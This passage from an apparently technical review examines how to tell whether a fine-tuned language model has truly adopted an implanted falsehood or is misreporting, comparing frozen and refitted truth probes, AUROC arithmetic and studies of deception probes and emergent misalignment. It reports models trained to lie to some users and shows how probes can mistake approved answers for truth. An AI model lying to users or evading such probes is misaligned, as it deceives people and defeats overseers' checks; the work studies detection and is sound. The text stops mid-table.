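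Rewarding the model for using the fact without naming the tag raised the share of conversations in which it maintained the fact to 55%. It also produced a negative correlation (−0.37) between the falsity count and how strongly the model defended the fact.

However, the reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that the belief rate is harder to trust after training. In one of their failed runs, for example, a model trained at a higher learning rate stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

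The falsity count is a more independent check because it wasn't part of the reward. It would lose that advantage if developers trained models to keep the count low. The same would be true of a truth probe on the cake model.

### Gaps in models that nobody trained to misreport

Probes and answers disagree even in ordinary models, so a probe that favours 350°F while the model answers 450°F is weaker evidence of misreporting than it looks. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models trained only to predict text. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J's answers, of a linear probe on its last layer, and of a weighted average of the two.

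| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ: science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK: true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On CREAK, GPT-J's answers were about as accurate as chance, while a probe on its activations got 71% right. Nobody had rewarded GPT-J for saying false things, so something else must have caused the gap.

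Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do better on different questions, which is why combining them can help. They use "deception", in quotation marks and without implying intent, only for cases in which the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

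A probe also has an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because it learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of what looks like unexpressed knowledge may therefore only reflect the probe's training on the task.

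For the cake model, the baseline is how often the probe and the answers disagree on baking facts that the graders never evaluated. Suppose they disagree on 15% of those facts and on 20% of questions about cake temperature. The extra 5 points would be weak evidence of misreporting, especially if the original model also had a higher disagreement rate on temperature. A disagreement rate of 80% on temperature would be much stronger evidence.

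The tester should also look at the probabilities behind the model's answer, as a more recent experiment illustrates. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The conclusion was valid in half of the 1,200 questions. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, yet a probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

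Most of the information that made the model seem to know the answers and withhold them was also in its output scores. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score. Qwen always scored "YES" above "NO", but by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Ranking the conclusions by this margin gave an AUROC of 0.89 without any probe. When Villuri and colleagues required a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe did only slightly better than the margin, with an AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.980.

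For the cake model, this means comparing the probabilities of "350" and "450" before and after fine-tuning, and asking yes-or-no questions about both temperatures. If the model says "yes" to both 450°F and 350°F, it may only have become more likely to agree. If 350°F remains a close second in the output, the tester can find the old answer without a probe. A probe adds information when it favours 350°F and the output shows no sign of that answer.

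Probes don't always find something. Villuri and colleagues also asked the model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe and the margin had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.54. If neither favours 350°F in the cake model, the old belief may be gone, or it may be stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Likelihood, common belief and fiction

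The most worrying possibility is that a probe meant to detect truth might track likelihood instead. Language models learn to predict text, so their activations are bound to encode which sentences are probable. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers that give 450°F makes a sentence ending in "450°F" more probable, whether or not the model believes it. A probe that tracked likelihood would indicate a changed belief in both cases.

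Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation with text that makes no factual claim. They ended each passage with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and fitted probes to tell the two apart. These probes worked on some sets of true and false statements but did worse than chance on others, particularly those in which the true statements were less probable, as can happen with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish vocabulary. Truth probes fitted on both plain and negated statements did well on negated ones, so they must detect more than likelihood.

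Other evidence from the same experiments is less reassuring. When Marks and Tegmark pushed Llama 2 13B along the direction for likely text, the model labeled false vocabulary statements as true almost as readily (a score of 0.70) as when they used a truth direction fitted on statements about cities (0.77). This may not mean much, because truth and probability are closely correlated in plain vocabulary statements, but Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain it. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

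To check whether the probe on the cake model is just detecting likely text, the tester can score "Cakes bake at 450°F" and "Cakes do not bake at 450°F", which end in the same words. If the probe scores both as true, it is probably responding to the familiar ending. If it scores only the first as true, likelihood is a less convincing explanation, unless fine-tuning also taught the model to reject the negated sentence.

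A probe that tracked common belief instead of truth would cause the opposite mistake. A model that has come to believe 450°F is correct may still know that most people recommend 350°F. The probe would then favour 350°F, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was misreporting. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training statements can't entirely remove this problem, because researchers can only label statements they are sure about. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge the same limitation in their own data.

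Testing a probe on popular misconceptions can at least reveal the problem. A capable model usually knows that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from space, so a probe that scores that claim as true is unsuitable for the cake model. But a probe that passes this check might still track what experts or textbooks accept, which usually matches what the model believes until fine-tuning makes the two differ.

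The probe might also treat claims as true when they are true only in a story. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined this in 16 openly available models. They fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, statements from fiction such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements about places and things they had invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then relabelled one of these groups as true, refitted the probe on the same activations, and counted how many statements it classified differently.

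| Subject | Verdicts changed after relabelling made-up statements | Verdicts changed after relabelling fictional statements |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Definitions of words | 40.6% | 8.2% |

Relabelling fiction changed few verdicts because the models represent familiar fiction quite separately from fact. For cities, the average distance in activation space between fictional and true statements was 2.28, compared with 0.40 between false and true ones. The activations therefore contain enough information for a probe to distinguish "true in a story" from "true", if its training data make that distinction.

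Statements about unfamiliar things are harder to classify. The made-up cities were only 0.58 away from the true statements, so a probe trained to classify them as true also changed how it classified real cities. The models stayed the same, so these changes came from the tester's choice of labels, not from a change of belief. This matters most for implanted facts about invented people and theories, such as Dr Elena Marconi's discovery about traders. The cake claim concerns familiar things, so it should be easier to classify, but Dies and colleagues didn't test anything like oven temperatures. The tester can refit the probe with several different sets of training statements, and should distrust its result for 450°F if it changes between sets.

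## Does a probe trained before fine-tuning still measure belief afterwards?

Dies and colleagues relabelled their training statements, which changed the probe but not the model. With the cake model, the tester usually fits a probe on the original model and applies the same probe to the new activations after fine-tuning has changed the weights. This is a *frozen probe*. The alternative is a *refitted probe*, which the tester fits on the fine-tuned model.

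Suppose a frozen probe scored "Cakes bake at 450°F" as false before fine-tuning and scores it as true afterwards. The model may have changed its belief. Fine-tuning may instead have shifted the model's activations in general, so that the old probe no longer classifies them correctly. Or the probe may never have measured belief, only something that correlated with it until the graders approved a falsehood. Refitting the probe can correct for shifted activations, but the refitted probe may still measure something other than belief.

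### How a frozen score can change when the belief does not

Before the sigmoid function, a linear probe's raw score is

s = w · x + b

with activation x, weights w and offset b. Freezing the probe keeps w and b as they were. If fine-tuning moves a statement's activation from x to x′, the score therefore changes by

s′ − s = w · (x′ − x)

Only movement along w affects the score. Fine-tuning could move every activation a long way at right angles to w without changing the frozen probe's scores. A small movement along w changes the scores even if it has nothing to do with truth.

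The simplest such movement shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose true statements score close to +2 and false ones close to −2, and the probe classifies anything above 0 as true. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the probe classifies everything as false. A tester who looked only at "Cakes bake at 350°F" would conclude that the model no longer believed it. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the statements hasn't changed.

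Fine-tuning can also rotate the line from the average false statement to the average true one. If this line has length D and originally points along the probe's direction w, its component along w after a rotation by an angle θ is D cos θ. A frozen probe therefore keeps about 87% of the separation after a 30° rotation.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, relates this loss to AUROC. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and let d be the distance between the two averages divided by that width. Then

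AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If d is 3, the AUROC is 0.983. A 30° rotation reduces d to 2.6 and the AUROC to 0.967, which a tester would hardly notice. A 60° rotation reduces it to 0.86, and at 90° the probe is guessing.

If the two cake sentences differed only in truth, a rotation of less than 90° could only bring the frozen probe's two scores closer together, not make it score 450°F above 350°F. Real sentences also differ in other ways, such as how familiar they are to the model, and fine-tuning can rotate one of those differences onto w. A reversal of the scores is therefore better evidence of a changed belief than a shrinking gap, but it isn't conclusive.

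### How far do the directions rotate?

Tsatsos measured both rotation and its effect on probe performance, but for probes that detect harmful requests, not truth probes. The probes distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos fitted a probe on each of four base models (models that have had only pre-training) and applied it unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of that model, a chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by fine-tuning the base models on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

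The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the frozen probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. Refitting a probe on the distilled models raised the AUROC only 0.006 to 0.033 above the frozen probe's.

In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% the cosine formula predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights, where it couldn't affect the scores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt was longer than average, rotated by similar amounts under distillation. A rotation of 30° may therefore be an ordinary side effect of heavy fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that training changed the property the probe was meant to detect.

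The cut-off held up less well than the ranking. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same cut-off flagged 38% to 68%, which is consistent with an upward shift in the scores.

These results are encouraging for the cake model, but the experiment tests only whether a probe still works after training shifts the activations in general. The successors' training didn't single out a few harmful requests and teach the model to treat them as safe, so we still don't know whether a probe responds correctly when training targets particular claims, as the graders did with cake temperatures.

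Tsatsos also looked at models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to those of the original models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, so this comparison couldn't test whether a probe survives a real change. But *The Truth Was Never Gone*, summarizing earlier work, reports that deception probes have degraded under ordinary reinforcement learning that never targeted them.

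The best evidence on rotation in truth probes comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who compared the weights of probes fitted before and after several kinds of training. The cosine between two probes is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Persona fine-tuning used 300 in-character answers for each character. Open Character Training goes further, teaching the model a written description of a character's voice and worldview. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

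| Training | Model | Layer | Cosine | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning, 30 characters | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 0.97 | 14° |
| Persona fine-tuning, 15 characters | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0.82 | 35° |
| Open Character Training, 15 characters | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0.40 | 66° |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0.58 | 55° |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 3 8B | 24 | 0.49 | 61° |
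| Emergent misalignment | Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 | 0.35 | 70° |

Persona fine-tuning has two figures because Sturgeon and colleagues measured it at two layers and over different sets of characters. They don't discuss the difference between the figures, and they use the layer 30 figure, 0.97, to contrast persona fine-tuning's stability with the rotation under emergent misalignment. The fairer comparison for Llama is at layer 56, where the difference is still clear but much smaller, with a cosine of 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.58 for emergent misalignment. At the same layer, Open Character Training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did, so the amount of rotation doesn't reliably show how much a model's beliefs about the world have changed.

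All these cosines may exaggerate the rotation. Two probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree, because fitting a probe chooses somewhat arbitrarily among weights that work about equally well. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the old and new probes' weights had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77, even though the directions between the group averages had cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 and the frozen probes worked nearly as well as before. A low cosine between weights is therefore a reason to check whether the frozen probe still works.

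Activations can also change without any training, for example when the format of the input changes. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their truth probes on plain text but applied them to statements in chat format. In Llama, a probe from layer 56 still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but probes from layers 24 to 30 did no better than chance. A tester who uses different formats before and after fine-tuning could easily mistake the effect of the format for that of fine-tuning.

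### Which findings held on the frozen probe?

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues put their scores on a common scale. They gave known falsehoods an average of 0 and known truths an average of 1:

c = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Here m_F and m_T are the average raw scores of the known false and known true statements. Subtracting m_F removes a shift common to all scores, and dividing by the distance between the averages corrects for a general loss of separation between true and false statements.

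After emergent misalignment, false statements denying historical atrocities scored as more true. With a probe refitted on each model, their scores rose by 0.41 in Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.16 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.29 in Llama. With the frozen probe on its original scale, they rose more, by 0.53, 0.52 and 0.48 respectively, so the finding doesn't depend on refitting. But the frozen probe's figures may include a general upward shift, which the original scale doesn't correct for. The refitted probes showed almost no rise for ordinary factual statements in Llama and Qwen 3, which is some evidence against such a shift.

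Open Character Training gave a more complicated result. Sturgeon and colleagues compared how far training raised the probe scores of falsehoods the character would have believed with how far it raised those of falsehoods the character would have rejected. In Llama, the difference was 0.20 on refitted probes but 0.04 on the frozen one. When they kept the frozen probe's direction and recalculated its scale from known statements in the trained model, the difference rose to 0.39. They conclude that the effect lies along the old truth direction and that the old scale understated it.

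The jump from 0.04 to 0.39 probably comes from the division by m_T − m_F. A general shift can't explain it, because it would affect both kinds of falsehood equally and cancel out. The two kinds had scored about the same before training, so a tenfold increase suggests that the gap between known truths and known falsehoods along the old direction had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. If so, the frozen probe was barely separating the statements that define its scale, and recalculating the scale also magnified any other difference between the two kinds of falsehood about tenfold. The result was positive for all 15 characters, which makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but the size of the difference is less reliable than the 0.39 figure suggests.

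After the same training, refitted probes on Llama gave modern truths lower scores if the character's era would have rejected them. The frozen probe didn't show this in Llama, though it did show a small effect in Qwen 3 8B. The refitted probes might have picked up the topic of the statements instead of their truth. When the researchers removed the direction that best separated the falsehoods a character would believe from those the character would reject, the gap between their scores shrank to 61% of its original size in Llama and 78% in Qwen. Much of the effect remained, but topic may account for some of it.

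For persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues also applied both probes to both models. The numbers below are average raw scores over 30 characters and 14,400 statements.

| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Persona model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

A tester who gave each model its own probe would report a fall of 0.72, from −0.89 to −1.61, but more than half of that fall comes from changing the probe. The two probes still ranked statements almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99 for the Darwin model. Testers therefore shouldn't compare raw scores from different probes, even when the probes' rankings closely match.

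### When refitting finds the same change

If a frozen probe performs worse after fine-tuning but refitting it restores its performance, the activations have probably just moved. If refitting doesn't help, the model may now represent the difference between true and false less clearly.

The second pattern appeared in the independent probe experiments on small Llama 3 models, where training on false facts narrowed the gap between the average scores of plain truths and plain falsehoods. Refitting the probe did not undo the narrowing. The old and new probe directions had cosine similarities above 0.8, so rotation was not the main cause. The experimenter concludes that truth had become less linearly separable, meaning that a linear probe could not separate true statements from false ones as well as before.

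The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The gap between average probabilities can narrow while the probe still ranks every true statement above every false one. If every true statement scores 0.7 and every false one 0.03, the gap is only 0.67 but the AUROC is 1. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on false claims about arithmetic lowered the average for true statements from 0.90 to 0.70 and left the average for false ones almost unchanged. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the cake documents raised the average for false statements from 0.08 to 0.18 and left the average for true ones at 0.94. The models may have become less certain, or the scores may have shifted without affecting how well the probe separates the two groups. An AUROC for the same statements would help distinguish these possibilities.

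A small drop in one statement's probe score is weak evidence that the model's belief changed. Training on the cake documents lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score for plain truths unrelated to the trained claim from 0.90 to 0.83. A drop of the same size for "Cakes bake at 350°F" therefore wouldn't indicate a changed belief.

Sutradhar and Roger faced the same question with their Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation suggests. A lens fitted on the original Qwen3-8B listed almost no words such as "false" for a model trained to accept tagged facts. This could mean that the model had stopped treating those facts as false, or that the old lens no longer worked. To check, they fitted a new lens on each trained model. The new lenses still listed nearly the same number of falsity words for a false fact in the tag as for a true one, with a difference of at most 0.004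 in every model.

In the same trained models, the old lens also still found some falsity words for plainly false statements without the tag, but almost none for the same statements inside it. The near-zero counts are therefore unlikely to be due to moved activations. Refitting a lens also avoids one weakness of refitting a truth probe. The lens learns how activations lead to the model's output without using true and false labels, so it can't learn the wrong meaning for them. Its results do depend on which words the researchers count.

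### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A refitted probe can only be as good as its labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how badly refitting can go wrong, using a game about a secret value. The system prompt states the value, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give allies the true value and rivals the opposite one, in a letter code that changes with every prompt.

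Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe for the expected answer would be fitted on the same activations and labels, so it would be the same probe. More data from allies could not show whether the probe detects the truth or the expected answer. The paper calls this "perfect aliasing".

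With rivals, the two come apart. The expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so every statement that counts as a 1 under one set of labels counts as a 0 under the other. Swapping the labels reverses every pair that AUROC compares, and therefore

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

If the expected-answer labels are the reverse of the truth labels, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 as a truth detector has an AUROC of 0.9 as a detector of the expected answer. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A score far below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

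In the main experiment, reinforcement learning had taught Gemma 2 9B to lie to rivals, and the model did so in every test conversation. At the last layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals over three training runs, which means it ranked the true value almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on conversations with both groups, using the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true value.

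The second probe was trained on about 700 examples, compared with roughly 350 for the first, and some of them were correctly labelled conversations with rivals. Both were advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the true value.

Fitting on allies alone didn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the flag, and on those the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The results also depended on the layer. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe worked perfectly at some earlier layers, but its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and to 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The paper cites similar work by Mallen and colleagues, in which probes from middle layers usually followed the correct answer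 while those from later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A tester should therefore check several layers, especially if the chosen one is near the output.

Refitting a probe can even make something appear to have changed when the model's weights are the same. In another experiment, the researcher told an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to lie to rivals, wording the instruction in 15 ways. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted on one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfectly accurate on allies.

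A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. The researcher also made a version of the game in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals in the original game fell to an AUROC of 0.282 when applied unchanged to this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The frozen probe may have learned something specific to reading a value off the prompt.

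The main result is also limited as evidence of belief because the prompt stated the secret value. The probe may have found a stored copy of the prompt's wording rather than anything like a judgement about what is true. The probe's success alone also can't show that the model reasons and acts from the value, which the definition of belief used here requires. When the researcher pushed the Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

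### From the game to graded falsehoods

We can only infer that the cake model behaves like this game, because the game involved no graders and no false beliefs, but the two problems have a similar structure. Ordinary statements such as "Paris is in France", on which truth and approval coincide, correspond to the allies, and "Cakes bake at 450°F" corresponds to a rival.

If a probe fitted on ordinary statements scores 450°F as true after fine-tuning, it may be tracking which answer the graders approved rather than a change in the model's belief. On questions where the graders approved the false answer and rejected the true one, an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for approval.

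The opposite result is more informative. If the frozen probe still scores 350°F above 450°F while the model answers 450°F, the probe can't be tracking the model's answer or the graders' approval. It might still be tracking common belief, as probes can.

Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model doesn't solve the problem, because the tester doesn't know how to label the trained claim. Labelling 450°F as something the model believes assumes the answer. Labelling it as false trains the probe to find any difference between the trained claim and ordinary truths, and Slocum and colleagues showed with their stricter probes that such a difference may be only a trace of how the model learned the claim. If the tester leaves the claim out, the probe is again fitted on ordinary statements, for which truth and approval still coincide.

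The tester could better separate them before fine-tuning, when there is good reason to think that the model believes 350°F. The tester could ask the original model factual questions, instructing it sometimes to answer correctly and sometimes to give the answer that a mistaken grader wants. A probe fitted on both cases, with real-world truth as the label, couldn't succeed just by following the expected answer. Popular misconceptions that the model knows are false could serve the same purpose, since many people would approve of them. The tester would then freeze this probe and apply it after fine-tuning.

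This approach can mislabel some cases, because a prompt can change what a model treats as true for the length of a conversation. Following an instruction may also look different inside the model from giving an answer that training has rewarded thousands of times. Even a probe fitted on both kinds of case can fail when the task changes, as happened in the second version of the game.

### What anchor statements can check

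*Anchor statements* are statements known to be true or false that the fine-tuning didn't cover, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The tester scores them with the frozen probe before and after fine-tuning. If their scores have shifted, the activations probably have too, and the tester can use the anchors and the formula for c to put the cake scores back on a common scale.

The following numbers are invented. They use the earlier shift of −3, and the figures in brackets are the scores on the common scale.

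| Statement | Before fine-tuning | After, belief unchanged | After, belief revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| True anchors, average | +2.0 (1.00) | −1.0 (1.00) | −1.0 (1.00) |
| False anchors, average | −2.0 (0.00) | −5.0 (0.00) | −5.0 (0.00) |
| Cakes bake at 350°F | +1.6 (0.90) | −1.4 (0.90) | −4.6 (0.10) |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | −1.8 (0.05) | −4.8 (0.05) | −1.2 (0.95) |

In the last two columns, the raw scores for the two temperatures are negative, and a probe with its old cut-off would classify both as false. The common scale shows that nothing about cakes has changed in the third column and that the preference between the two temperatures has reversed in the last.

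The anchors' AUROC provides a separate check. If it was 0.98 before fine-tuning and is still 0.97, the frozen probe still separates ordinary truths from falsehoods, however much the direction has rotated. If it has fallen to 0.6, putting the scores on a common scale won't fix the probe, because the averages of the true and false anchors will be close together and dividing by the small distance between them will exaggerate minor differences. The tester should report that distance along with the recalculated scores.

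Statements about Paris may also miss a shift that affects only sentences about baking. Some anchors should therefore be about baking, such as the true "Meringue contains egg white" and the false "Meringue contains egg yolk", as long as the graders never scored them. Comparing otherwise identical sentences that say 350°F and 450°F removes a shift that affects all sentences about baking, but not one that affects only the phrase the graders rewarded.

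Fine-tuning may also have affected the anchors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, training on false baking advice lowered the average score of plain truths about other subjects. Before relying on an anchor, the tester should check that the fine-tuned model still answers the matching question correctly. The tester should also use enough anchors that a few bad ones don't matter.

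Anchors can't show whether the probe measures truth or approval, because the graders would have accepted the true anchors and rejected the false ones. Both probes in the 0.080 and 0.986 comparison had passed the equivalent test perfectly. An unfamiliar true baking fact that the graders taught can't settle the question either, because it is also both true and approved, but it does show how far successful teaching normally moves a score.

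### Choosing between a frozen and a refitted probe

Each kind of probe can fail in its own way, so the tester should report both, along with each one's AUROC on the anchors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also recommends reporting a frozen probe beside refitted ones before treating a difference between their scores as a change in the model. The table assumes that the model answers 450°F and that the original probe gave 350°F the higher score.

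| Frozen probe prefers | Refitted probe prefers | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 350°F | 350°F | The model still represents the old answer as true, or both probes track common belief |
| 450°F | 450°F | The belief has changed, or both probes follow the approved answer |
| 350°F | 450°F | Refitting has picked up the approved answer, or the old direction no longer tracks the model's belief |
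| 450°F | 350°F | The activations have moved so that the old probe misreads them, or the refitted probe has found a different property |

When the frozen and refitted probes disagree, the anchors can sometimes show which to trust. If the frozen probe still ranks the anchors nearly as well as before, including those about baking, it deserves more weight because its definition of "true" was set before the graders had any influence. If it ranks them badly and the refitted probe ranks them well, the frozen probe's score means little. If both rank them well, the probes probably measure different things, and more anchors of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement.

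The tester can also apply the refitted probe to the original model, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their persona probes. The original model presumably believed 350°F. If the refitted probe gives 450°F the higher score even there, it is a poor measure of belief about cakes, and the same result in the fine-tuned model shouldn't count as evidence that the belief changed. If it gives 350°F the higher score in the original model and 450°F the higher score in the fine-tuned one, something about the representation of the two temperatures has changed, but that could still be which one the graders approve of.

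## Where do the tests disagree, and what can explain it?

A frozen and a refitted probe can disagree about the same model, as can a probe and the model's behaviour, or two tests of behaviour. Few of the experiments described so far were designed to compare the tests. Two papers from 2026 applied several tests to the same fine-tuned models, and a paper from 2025 compared what models said with their multiple-choice answers before and after reward training.

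### Training on answers of graded wrongness

Besides their work on single facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in four subjects: school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sport. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question, then rewrote it three times, making it worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the versions into five sets. In an example from a smaller model, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid in the mildest trivia set and floating in the Gulf of Mexico in the worst.

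The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen on each set, plus controls on correct answers, and tested each copy on new questions from the same subject. Each copy first wrote answers freely, then chose between six options, the true answer and one from each set. For the multiple-choice test, they averaged the copy's probabilities over different orders of the options. They also measured how well a linear truth probe separated true answers from wrong ones.

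The copies' written answers were about as wrong as those in training, but in multiple choice the copies still favoured the true answer. The worse the training answers were, though, the less well the probe separated answers like them from true ones. A tester would diagnose misreporting from the multiple-choice results alone, but would conclude from the probe alone that the worst answers had changed the model's beliefs the most.

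The answer format may explain part of this. The copies were trained to write wrong answers, but not to choose a letter in a multiple-choice question, and trained behaviour can fail to carry over to an unfamiliar format. Training also taught them only to be wrong in general, so they had no specific falsehood to believe about the new questions. The cake model's graders, by contrast, taught it one specific temperature.

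The probe's result is harder to interpret because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues don't report whether they refitted the probe after fine-tuning, and it could mislead either way. Emergent misalignment can rotate the truth direction, and these copies became broadly misaligned. Damaged knowledge is a less likely explanation, because scores on a general knowledge test held up for most of the sets.

After training on mildly wrong mathematics solutions, about 4% of a copy's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst solutions. In all four subjects, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more often the trained copy gave misaligned answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what a copy says and what it still represents as true. But the least believable answers are also the most absurd.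 A model trained to say that the Eiffel Tower is in the sea might start to act like a careless or malicious character, whatever it believes about the tower's location.

### Does broad misbehaviour reveal a surviving belief?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues examined this explanation more closely in their experiment on single facts. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true. These include the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's cannabis law, but also facts about Pluto and mitochondria. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either version of it. In one of the Brexit questions, for example, a Londoner wants help planning a weekend in Paris.

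The false answers came from two kinds of prompt. One instructed the model to assert the falsehood, and the other described a world in which the falsehood was true and told the model that it knew this.

After training, they scored true and false statements about each fact with a truth probe and calculated the surviving belief in the truth:

S = (m_true − m_false) / σ_control

Here m_true and m_false are the average scores of the true statements and the implanted false ones, and σ_control is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by σ_control makes S comparable across facts. In a made-up example, σ_control is 0.8. If the true statements average 1.5 and the false ones 0.3, S is 1.5, so the true statements still score higher. If they average 0.4 and 0.8, S is −0.5, so the false statements now score higher.

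All the models asserted the falsehood in writing. Among those trained on instructed answers, the models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 figure seems to exclude the Pluto model, because that model misbehaved more than its surviving belief predicted. The correlations are imprecise because there are so few facts. For a sample of 12, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one between about 0.35 and 0.93.

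Training on the described world made S negative for most facts, which suggests belief revision. On the first set of questions, these models misbehaved less than the instructed ones for all 12 facts, though the difference was close to zero for a few.

We don't yet have enough evidence to treat misbehaviour as a reliable sign of a surviving belief, which would let a tester find out whether the cake model was misreporting without asking it about cakes. Even at the same level of surviving belief, models trained on the described world misbehaved less than the instructed ones, so a tester can't infer that level from the amount of misbehaviour alone. The datasets also differed in ways other than believability. In an analysis of seven facts, the instructed answers showed stronger signs of sycophancy, or eagerness to please, for every fact, which could itself contribute to the misbehaviour.

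The two experiments also give opposite results if the probe is the measure of belief. In the graded experiment, misbehaviour was highest where the probe was worst at separating trained answers from true ones, while in the single-fact experiment it was highest where the truth most clearly outranked the falsehood. The results match only if multiple-choice probabilities are the measure of belief in the first experiment, although Villegas-Suarez and colleagues present them as the same pattern.

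For now, broad misbehaviour correlates with misreporting but isn't a test for it. At most, a tester could compare the cake model with a twin that the same graders trained to say 350°F. Models trained on the true version of each fact misbehaved as often as the original model, so if the cake model misbehaved much more than its twin, that would be weak evidence of misreporting. A small difference would mean little, because one wrong temperature among thousands of ordinary answers may have too weak an effect to detect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the relationship may not hold for reward training.

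### Personas, character training and harmful advice

Models that misbehave can also shift towards believing falsehoods, as Sturgeon and colleagues found in models trained on bad medical advice. They compared those models with others trained to play historical characters.

The researchers used two behavioural tests alongside the probe. In the first, they wrote a false claim into the model's opening answer, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and counted how often the model stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim and counted how often the model reasoned from it. The probe shift below was measured with refitted probes on the common scale, where known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1.

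| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift | Defence rate | Downstream use |
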